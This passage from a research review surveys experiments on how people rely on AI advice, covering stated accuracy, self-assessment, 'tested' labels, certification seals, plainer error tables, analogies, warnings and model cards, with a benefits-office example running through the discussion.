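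The one exception was people who had read that the model was 90 per cent accurate, saw it score 55 per cent, and scored even lower themselves. They did not clearly increase their reliance on it. A large gap between stated and observed accuracy may put people off a model that is still better than they are. The feedback screen always showed both the model's score and the participant's, so the experiment can't show whether people changed their reliance because of what they learned about the model or about themselves.

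In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured self-assessment directly. They asked 732 people to judge the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Of these, 493 saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Its accuracy would have put it in the top 6 per cent of people working alone.

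Without AI, 79.5 per cent of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The AI raised average accuracy from 65.5 to 72.4 per cent, but 68 per cent of the participants who had it did worse than they would have by always copying its answer. A description that compares an AI with human performance is useful only if readers know roughly how good they are themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks she is among the best would conclude from it that she should often overrule the AI.

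People with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, a one standard deviation improvement in the accuracy of self-assessment was associated with a gain about 1.4 points larger. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively badly where it was wrong, as would be expected if overconfidence led people to ignore good advice and underconfidence led them to accept bad advice.

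Overrating oneself is therefore a plausible cause of underreliance, but probably not the only one. Caplin and colleagues measured people's self-assessment without changing it, so people who judged their own ability accurately may have differed in other ways. Their main result still held after they accounted for scores on a reasoning test and errors in measuring ability. They also cite a study of radiologists who used an AI's predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own information, so the AI didn't improve their performance.

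A deployer can reduce this problem without new technology. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make predictions on their own before they use a model, so that they can see how good they are. In her trial on 200 typed forms, the benefits office manager could show each clerk the clerk's own score beside the tool's.

### How far the results apply to deployers

Most of the participants were paid online workers doing tasks that required no special training. In the experiment with confidence scores, people working alone were right on only 53.6 per cent of the first 20 dates, barely better than guessing. An experienced claims handler knows her work much better and might pay less attention to an accuracy figure, or she might overrate herself and ignore a tool that is better than she is. The experiments don't show which is more likely. A bonus of a few dollars had no effect, but that doesn't show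 how people would act when a mistake could harm a patient or get them fired.

The participants also had much better information than most operators. In the speed-dating experiments that stated an accuracy figure, people saw a reminder of it beside every prediction, and after 20 cases they received exact scores for themselves and the model. An insurer, by contrast, may learn that a rejected claim was valid only if the customer appeals. The stated figure might influence operators there for longer, since they would get little other evidence of the system's accuracy. If operators are never told the figure, they may instead judge the system by whether it agrees with them, as in the first experiment by Lu and Yin.

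A director choosing a product is like the participants before they received feedback, when the stated accuracy influenced them most. But she chooses once for thousands of cases and can usually compare several suppliers. An experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), which Yin and colleagues describe, is closer to her decision. People chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting reoffending, which differed in several features. They paid most attention to the amount of training data, who had made the model, and its stated accuracy. They paid less attention to whether the training data was relevant, although a model trained on a huge number of older defendants may be no use for younger ones.

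The speed-dating experiments are also limited because they mainly measured how often people followed the model, not whether they followed it on the right cases. In the first experiment, following the model more often mostly helped participants, because it was better than nearly all of them. If the benefits office's clerks also followed their model more often because of a high stated accuracy, they would make more mistakes on handwritten forms.

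The models were also simple classifiers, whose answers were clearly right or wrong. A language model that drafts letters or summarises case files may be partly right, and its test record may contain dozens of scores on different benchmarks. Even for classifiers, people do not give every measure equal weight. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) on four imagined applications, such as monitoring electricity use. People judging whether a classifier was good enough tended to care more about the share of real events it caught than about the share of its alarms that were right. They might therefore accept the benefits office's fraud check, despite its many false alarms.

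## Experiments on telling people that a system has been tested

Deployers often tell their staff that a system has passed its tests without giving any figures. The benefits office manager might announce only that the form-checking tool is "certified". A clerk who hears this wouldn't know whether the tool gets 82 or 98 per cent of forms right, or that it does badly on handwriting. Two aircraft-identification experiments measured how much people rely on a system described as tested, and several others measured the effect of certification labels.

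### Identifying aircraft with a tested adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with 10 seconds for each of the first five and 7 seconds for each of the last five, which were harder to see.

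Participants gave a first answer, and in most cases they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as "still undergoing testing and being trained". Horowitz and Kahn randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so the advice was right about half the time under either description.

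People changed their answers in 23 per cent of cases with advice. The switch fraction would be higher, because it counts only cases where the advice disagreed with the first answer. On a two-way question, advice that is randomly right half the time will disagree with anyone's first answer about half the time, so people switched in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

Describing the adviser as tested raised the switching rate by 1.7 percentage points for AI advice and 1.6 for human advice. Only a very large experiment could reliably detect effects this small. Among people with AI advice, making the aircraft harder to identify had twice the effect of describing the adviser as tested. Horowitz and Kahn also report that people followed humans more than AI when the adviser was described as tested, and AI more than humans when it was not. This is hard to reconcile with their estimates, because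 the description would have to matter clearly more for human advice than for AI advice.

The description made a substantial difference to people with above-average trust in AI generally, but little difference to those with below-average trust. People who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly switched about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Those who had done badly in practice switched at much the same rate either way, perhaps because they felt they needed any help they could get.

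The description covered training as well as testing, so the word "testing" may not account for the whole effect. An adviser still learning the job is probably worse at it, whether or not anyone has tested it. The description also included a claim that the testing matched the conditions of the task, which few certificates can include.

Switching also varied with how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching in response to AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent near the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

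The curve shows only how often people switched, but there is some evidence on whether they were right to. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. However, only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly, so the top of the curve is based on few people.

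### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the junior military staff who identify aircraft. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

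| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year and place | 2025, United States | 2022, nine countries |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when the adviser was tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier cases with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |

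Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as tested, but the description made almost no difference to civilians. The civilian result doesn't contradict the first experiment, because a sample this small could easily miss an effect of 1.7 points. The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high for both groups, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, without explanation.

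Kahn and colleagues measured errors only on the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The error rates in the table are shares of all cases with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, and civilians 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, partly because they responded to the adviser's test status. But in this experiment a tested adviser was no more likely to be right than an untested one, so the cadets' response shows that they paid attention to test status, not that it improved their decisions.

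Telling participants that the adviser had been tested may even have made their answers worse. Suppose a cadet identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and disagrees with advice that is no better than a coin toss. She is still right 77 per cent of the time, so if she switches merely because the adviser has been tested, she will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Outside the experiment, tested systems are probably better on average, so deferring to them could help her. Researchers could test this by making the tested adviser more accurate than the untested one and measuring whether people who respond to the description get more answers right.

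The cadets' lower error rate is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation, because people who ignore all advice never follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, and found it in 44.4 per cent of cases for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures appear to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. If they did not, people would have rejected about nine in ten of the correct recommendations they needed, because only about half of the advice was correct. The finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice is therefore unreliable.

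The published counts allow a rough check on whether people switched in the right cases. If exactly half the advice was correct, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. Civilians switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The cadets' figure of 29 is very uncertain because chance could easily have shifted the split between correct and incorrect advice by ten cases or more. Still, civilians seem to have switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones, and cadets probably did not.

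So the cadets may well have used the advice more selectively, but this could be because they were better at identifying aircraft. A cadet who recognises an enemy tail shape will reject wrong advice whatever she thinks of AI. The difference between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five aircraft is only a crude measure of skill. In the same analysis, they found no detectable link between AI background and following wrong advice, which counts against their suggestion that West Point's teaching about AI protects cadets from this mistake.

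All the cadets took part in 2025 and all the civilians in 2022, so no adjustment can separate the effect of military education from that of three more years of experience with AI. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. That difference could reflect their training, the passage of time or their nationality. American students of the same age, tested in the same year, would make a better comparison group.

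### Measuring calibrated trust in the US military

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing for calibrated trust before a system goes into service. Under this guidance, testers should measure operators' trust in the system across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance. They should also assess whether operators know the system's limits and can predict its behaviour.

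If testers did all this, a commander would receive evidence about how soldiers use the system as well as how the system performs alone. But testers would need to look at which outputs soldiers follow, not just how many. The department acknowledges that it still needs new survey scales for several of the qualities it wants tested.

In 2023 the department established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop such methods. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Army's part of this work, in which researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. They gave soldiers questionnaires, recorded their conversations and filmed them using the equipment.

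Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones, developed mostly with civilians, did not cover topics such as whether a machine would give proper covering fire. In their analysis of the answers, the questions did not group together as expected, and they concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

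The programme has not yet shown whether soldiers' trust matches what the systems can do. The team collected some of the data needed to find out. It measured reliance and performance in a virtual environment, and gave three groups of soldiers drones that performed with varying success. But it was still analysing its data when it published the paper. The live drone exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and because of equipment problems only four of the six soldiers testing the armed robot could complete a round of practice.

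A study of crews operating armed robotic vehicles, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, comes closer to comparing trust with performance. Crews often earned qualifying gunnery scores, but even after substantial training they reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand. This could be underreliance or good judgement about an early prototype, since the scores measure the crew and vehicle together and may have been good because soldiers took over.

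In other work for the military, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a score based on checklists about how a team developed the system, such as whether users helped write the requirements. A good score might help testers plan, but it would not show whether a soldier knows when to overrule the system.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to making adoption decisions than cadets are. The officers rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems whose features varied at random. Average trust rose from 0.59 for systems with moderate precision to 0.70 for those with maximum precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. International regulation also raised trust. The officers therefore responded both to a description of performance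 and to the mere fact of outside oversight. But the survey did not measure whether they would use the systems, and the descriptions included casualties and mission success, which nobody can know before deployment.

A verdict such as "validated" means less for some kinds of system than for others. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, accepts such a verdict as a basis for trusting software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check each identification. It considers the verdict less suitable for language models that help with intelligence analysis and planning, where "better" is hard to measure.

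### Certification labels

Outside the military, a verdict often takes the form of a certification label, which shows that an organisation has checked a system against some standard. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, studied labels as a way to communicate audit results to people without technical training. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Labels increased people's trust and their stated willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. Another team later found similar effects in three studies, and found that seeing labelled systems made people trust unlabelled ones less. People could therefore trust a good system less because its supplier hasn't paid for certification.

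Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among those who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether telling people that an AI adviser had been formally verified affected their trust in it and how much money they would entrust to it. They asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. One group read about an AI adviser with no information on its quality. A second group was told that the adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation well known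 for inspecting cars. A third was told that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input. Such a proof might show that the adviser never recommends a high-risk portfolio to a cautious client. A fourth group read about a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment (euros) | Median investment (euros) |
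|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | 51,673 | 50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 54,454 | 50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 56,020 | 65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 59,696 | 62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a detectable effect on trust or on the amount invested. The higher median for the verified adviser may be due to chance. The amounts varied so much between people that the experiment can't rule out an increase of about 12,000 euros in the average investment, or a decrease of about 3,000. But people who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than people who were given no information about its quality. In an office, a clerk who feels she understands a tool may see less need to ask about its weaknesses.

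The wording may have weakened the certificate's effect. Participants read that certification ensured that the adviser met the necessary standards, but not that the adviser worked correctly. This is a fair description of many certificates, but advertisements rarely include such a caveat. The participants lived in Germany, where TÜV is a household name, so unfamiliarity with the issuer is unlikely to explain the result.

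Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the adviser had either gained 10 per cent or lost 3 per cent a year over five years. This changed trust much more than the certificate or the proof had, just as observed accuracy outweighed stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiments. Yet in a survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers considered certification very important when choosing a financial adviser.

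People's trust in a certified AI system seems to depend more on who issued the certificate than on what it covers. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that the certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people considered a system. The criteria and frequency of certification had moderate effects, and certification by the developer had almost none. People are right to discount a developer's own certificate, but a respected organisation can also issue a certificate that has little to do with accuracy.

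For high-risk uses, people in the study by Kahdan and colleagues trusted certificates for the AI application itself more than those for its development process or for the company's management of AI. This preference is sensible because a company with excellent procedures can still sell a tool that reads handwriting badly. For low-risk uses, certificates for the company's management of AI had the most effect.

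People can easily assume that a certificate covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified the business and security practices of online shops. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality. Clerks at the benefits office could make the same mistake if they took a data security certificate as evidence that the tool reads forms accurately.

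These experiments measured whether a label made people trust a system more, but not whether people trusted good systems more than bad ones. To measure calibration, researchers would need to give people systems of different quality, label only those that pass a test, and record which outputs people follow. Even if a label helped buyers choose better systems, the benefits office's clerks couldn't tell from it whether to trust the system differently on typed and handwritten forms.

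## Experiments on how results are presented

A certificate leaves out most of what testers learn about a system. A supplier could instead share the test results in a form that people without technical training can use. Researchers have tried plainer tables, analogies, warnings, practice sessions and interactive documents.

Any of these ways of presenting results could change a reader's understanding of the results, trust in the tool or reliance on it. Suppose the benefits office's supplier adds a line stating in its report that the tool gets about a third of handwritten forms wrong. A clerk may understand the line well enough to answer questions about it correctly, but still follow the tool just as often on handwritten forms. Few of the experiments measured all three outcomes.

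### Error tables in plain words

The standard way to report a classifier's mistakes is a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of prediction and truth. The matrix for the benefits office's fraud check on 10,000 applications would look like this, with technical terms in brackets.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 (true positives) | 490 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 9,310 (true negatives) |

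Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied how well laypeople read confusion matrices. They began with seven interviews and a survey of 102 people, using a table labelled only with the technical terms. Of those surveyed, 98 per cent had trouble with the terms, and about half were unsure in which direction to read the table. The table showed results from an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and one interviewee couldn't tell whether "positive" meant that the algorithm had labelled someone high risk or that the person had reoffended.

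The team then showed each of 483 online workers in the United States one of five displays of the same results. Participants answered 11 questions. For some, they had to find a number, and for others, they had to compare two groups or work out a percentage. For the hardest, they had to predict how the algorithm would treat a new defendant.

| Display | Correct answers (of 11) | "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) |
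|---|---|---|
| Table with technical terms | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Replacing the technical terms with labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended" produced the largest gain, and any supplier could do it in a few minutes. The flow chart was the only chart with a detectable overall advantage over the plainly labelled table. That advantage is less certain because the team tested three charts, and one could have passed the statistical test by chance. People who used the flow chart did not find it easier to understand, so a supplier that asks customers which format they prefer may not choose the format those customers read most accurately.

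Plain labels helped people find numbers and make predictions, but had no detectable effect on how well they answered questions that required comparisons or percentages. One of those questions asked what share of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. The benefits office manager needs the same calculation to learn that 72 per cent of her fraud alarms are false. A supplier would do better to print that share than to leave readers to work it out, although the supplier would need the office's own base rate to calculate it correctly.

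The experiment measured only understanding. Shen and colleagues did not ask about trust, and they could not measure reliance because participants never used the algorithm's predictions to make decisions.

### Analogies for an accuracy figure

Someone who can read a percentage may still have little sense of how good a 75 per cent accurate system is. Medicine has similar problems, and analogies such as "as a car alarm is to theft" have improved people's answers to some questions there. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether analogies also help people rely on AI appropriately.

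In the first of two studies, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loan applications. They gave a first answer, saw a system's recommendation and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read that the system was 75 per cent accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy saying that the system was about as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

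He and colleagues found no detectable differences in reliance or trust between the three groups. People who saw an analogy agreed with the system and switched to its answers about as often as the others, and were no better at judging when to do so. The groups also gave similar answers when asked how well they felt they understood the system, though the study did not test their actual understanding. Within the analogy group, people who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better.

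The analogy group also got fewer final answers right, 48 per cent compared with 54 per cent for people who saw only the recommendation and 55 per cent for those who saw the bare figure. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies drew attention to the chance of error, which made following the system feel riskier than it was. That should have led people in this group to follow the system less, but the study did not detect such a difference. They may have happened to be worse at judging loans on their own. All three groups would have scored 70 per cent by always following the system.

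In the second study, 248 people worked with all three analogies in turn. They were far more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 versus 1.7 on a six-point scale), but relied on the system about as much with each analogy. This suggests that a poor choice of analogy didn't cause the first result. The study could not retest whether analogies help, because everyone saw them, and it did not measure trust.

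Few participants may have needed the analogies to understand the percentage. Of the 102 people who saw an analogy in the first study, 57 commented on it unfavourably, and 14 of those said that the percentage was clear enough. According to He and colleagues, people may have relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, people judging loans alone got only 43 per cent right. An analogy describes the system, so it does not correct people's views of their own skill.

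### General statements about limitations

Many records also describe a system's weaknesses in general terms. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) studied how such a description affected 418 UK adults who rated an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the photograph, a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

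Participants first saw one of five introductions to the system:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same

The last introduction disclosed a limitation, but people who saw it reported more trust in individual predictions, about 73 out of 100 compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. The difference remained about 6 points after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI. People who saw this introduction also estimated the predictions' accuracy to be about 6 points higher. Trust in the system as a whole, which participants rated in a separate questionnaire, did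 not differ detectably after the same adjustment.

The demonstration may not have caused the increase. People who saw it had also seen two examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of example but no demonstration. Trust differed between those two groups by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

An extra 6 points of trust improves calibration if the system is right 80 per cent of the time but worsens it if the system is right 60 per cent of the time. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including the share of each participant's 15 cases that the system got right. The size of the gap between trust ratings and performance differed between the limitation group and the group with no examples on three of the six measures. For estimated accuracy, the gap differed on four. They regard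 this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limitations would calibrate trust best. Calibration did not improve detectably as people worked through the 15 cases.

The introductions explained about 3 per cent of the variation in these gaps, while the set of cases that people received explained 31 per cent for trust and 33 per cent for estimated accuracy. Part of that difference probably comes from how the gaps are calculated. The system did better on some of the five sets than on others, so the gaps would have differed between sets even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating. The cases and the introductions mattered almost equally for the ratings themselves, with the cases explaining 6 to 7 per cent of the variation and the introductions about 5 per cent.

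The study did not measure reliance, because participants rated predictions without making a decision about the lesions. It checked that participants had registered the limitation message but did not otherwise test their understanding. Even someone who fully understood the message would have had trouble using it, because a person looking at one photograph can't tell whether a slightly different photograph of the same lesion would have changed the prediction.

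### Warnings about particular kinds of case

A more specific warning could tell people which outputs to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", which are short statements of how accurate an AI is on one kind of case. The study recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers, and one saw the answers with behaviour descriptions.

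Each participant judged 30 items. The team had set the AI's answers in advance, so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items of one difficult kind and one of five of another. Both AI groups read that the AI was 90 per cent accurate, although it got 22 of the 30 items right (73 per cent). The third group also saw a warning with each difficult item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

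People with the AI and the warnings scored about 14 percentage points higher than people working alone on the hotel reviews (confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points higher on the birds (0 to 16). On the satellite images the three groups did not differ detectably, since people working alone already got about 90 per cent right. But comparisons with people working alone combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of having an AI. Compared with showing people the AI's answers alone, adding the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task.

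The best evidence for the warnings comes from a task of telling red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. People working alone did this fairly well. People with the AI but no warning did significantly worse, apparently because they followed its wrong answers. People with both the AI and the warning did about as well as people working alone. The experiment covered six difficult kinds of item and found a clear effect on only this one, but the effect was strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

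The hotel reviews show how people can have useful information and fail to act on it. The AI was right on only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who always gave the opposite answer would have been right on four in five. A participant who did this for both difficult kinds of review and followed the AI on the rest would have got 26 of the 30 right. People who saw the warnings scored lower on average than the AI, which got 22 right. Cabrera and colleagues think that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. People working alone got only 56 per cent of reviews right, so their own judgement was little help in deciding.

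A clerk at the benefits office is more like the people identifying woodpeckers. She gets 90 per cent of handwritten forms right on her own, so if she is warned that the tool gets only 68 per cent right, she can do better by reading them herself. She would still need to see the warning while handling a handwritten form. In the experiment, the warning appeared beside the item it concerned, so participants didn't have to remember it or work out when it applied. A sentence in a supplier's report would have much less effect unless the manager built it into the clerks' software or routine.

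Cabrera and colleagues also concluded that the warnings led people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, perhaps because its errors now seemed confined to a few predictable kinds. Such an effect is plausible and would be valuable, but the evidence for it is weak. Both AI groups did better on ordinary items than people working alone, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also had to infer reliance from accuracy, because participants did not give an answer before seeing the AI's.

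People who saw the warnings and people who did not gave similar ratings for how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. For the woodpeckers, reliance on the AI improved without a measurable change in trust, so a survey of the users would not have shown the improvement.

### Lessons and practice in finding errors

People might learn more from looking for a system's mistakes than from reading about them. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants judged ten reviews with an AI's help, completed a practice session and judged ten more. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten, and it highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer.

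In the practice session, participants examined eight more reviews. They decided whether the AI's answer was right, corrected its highlighting where they thought it was misleading, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without this exercise or any feedback.

The practice did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Both before and after it, they estimated on average that the AI had got about six of the last ten reviews right, when it had got eight. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, possibly by chance. They also did not rely on the AI more appropriately. They switched to its answer in 34 per cent of disagreements before the practice and 28 per cent afterwards, and their own accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent.

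He and colleagues suggest that the exercise put people off the AI by exposing its weaknesses early. The choice of examples may have made this worse, because the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews, compared with a fifth of the others. Anyone who took the practice session as typical would have greatly underestimated the AI's accuracy. A supplier that shows customers examples of its tool's errors should therefore also say how common those errors are.

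However, the practice may not have caused the decline. The change from the first set of reviews to the second did not differ detectably between the groups that practised and the control group. Participants took 51 minutes on average, and some may just have been tired by the end.

Teaching people about AI models in general is a gentler alternative. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. In their paper on analogies, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju cite evidence that people rely on models more appropriately after being told that models are less reliable on unusual data. A manager could explain this to clerks in a minute, and they would then have a reason to check an odd form carefully even if the supplier had never tested any like it.

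### Interactive model cards

Most of these experiments gave people one or two facts about a system, but a real model card contains dozens. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning, language processing and AI ethics about a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in tone. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in machine learning would understand the card or know how to act on it. Three pointed out that even machine learning students struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall".

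The team then built an interactive version. Users could test the model on sentences they typed in, upload their own data, and compare the model's performance on different groups of examples. The card included explanations of its terms and showed a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result.

Twenty analysts who used AI models at work without formal training in the field tried both versions. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 expected to use something like it in their daily work. Four found that it presented too much information. The interviews included no test questions, so they show only that people felt they understood more, and the flow chart experiment showed that felt and actual understanding can differ. Everyone saw the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, which may have improved the interactive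 card's ratings. The study did not measure whether anyone's trust became better calibrated or whether anyone relied on the model differently.

The participants nevertheless resembled deployers' staff more closely than the online workers in the other studies did. They included a finance director, a project manager and several business analysts, although half the group wrote code at least weekly.

Letting people try their own examples appeals to deployers because it adds some of their own cases to the test, but it also encourages people to judge a system on very few cases. One of the experts at first thought that the model did well on a particular group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the group contained. A manager who types in five sentences and gets five correct answers has learned very little, but may find them more convincing than a supplier's test on 1,000 sentences.

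### The drug facts box

In one precedent from medicine, a better presentation changed people's choices as well as their understanding. A drug facts box is a one-page table that lists a drug's benefits and side effects and shows how often each occurred in people who did and did not take the drug. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomised trials with about 450 American adults, published in 2009. Participants read real advertisements for two drugs, either as printed or with a drug facts box in place of the small print.

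In one trial, about seven in ten people who saw the box could say how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk of the condition it was meant to prevent, compared with about one in ten who saw the ordinary advertisement. In the other, about two-thirds of people who saw the boxes chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with about a third of those who did not. The choice was hypothetical, so the trial doesn't show what people would take when ill.

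The box shows what happens without the drug, a baseline that AI test records usually lack. An equivalent record for the benefits office would list the tool's accuracy on each kind of form next to the clerks' accuracy without it. Participants in the heartburn trial made a single choice between products with the document in hand, so the trial is better evidence about how a manager might choose a tool than about how a clerk might use one on her fiftieth form of the day.

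### From understanding to reliance

| Presentation | Understanding | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labels in an error table | improved | not measured | not measured |
| Flow chart of errors | probably improved a little more | not measured | not measured |
| Analogy for accuracy | no change in how well people felt they understood | no detectable change | no detectable change |
| General limitation, with examples | not tested | about 6 points higher than with no examples | not measured |
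| Warning beside difficult cases | not tested | no detectable change | improved on one of six difficult kinds |
| Practice in finding errors | no improvement | no detectable change | no improvement |
| Interactive model card | most users found it easier to understand | not measured | not measured |

Apart from the general lesson about unusual data, only the warning beside difficult cases has evidence that it makes people's reliance on AI more appropriate, and that evidence comes from one kind of item in one small experiment. There is good evidence that plain labels improve understanding, but none on how they affect reliance. The only evidence for the interactive card is its users' opinion that it is easier to understand.

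A person can act well on a test result only if they recognise the cases it applies to and have a better alternative in those cases. The warning about woodpeckers met both conditions. An analogy for overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between cases. The warnings about hotel reviews identified the right cases, but the people who received them were poor judges of reviews themselves. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people with high and low ability at a task.

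Understanding the test results probably matters more for the manager than these experiments suggest. She has time to study a table, and reading it correctly once can determine how her whole staff uses the tool. If she understands that the tool is worse than her clerks on handwritten forms, she can send those forms straight to a clerk without the tool's answer, so no clerk has to remember a warning. Participants in the AI experiments could only answer questions, rate a system or judge one case at a time, so none of them could make that kind of decision.

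## Surveys and interviews with deploying organisations

In the experiments, researchers gave participants information about a system, but an organisation buying an AI system has to ask for test results, find someone who can interpret them, and weigh them against price, security and the law. Evidence on how organisations do this comes mainly from interviews and a yearly survey of American hospitals.

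### Whether buyers ask for test results

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees who buy or oversee technology in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not develop AI systems themselves, so they depended on suppliers. In cities without AI standards, employees were often unsure what to ask, and suppliers did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the supplier.

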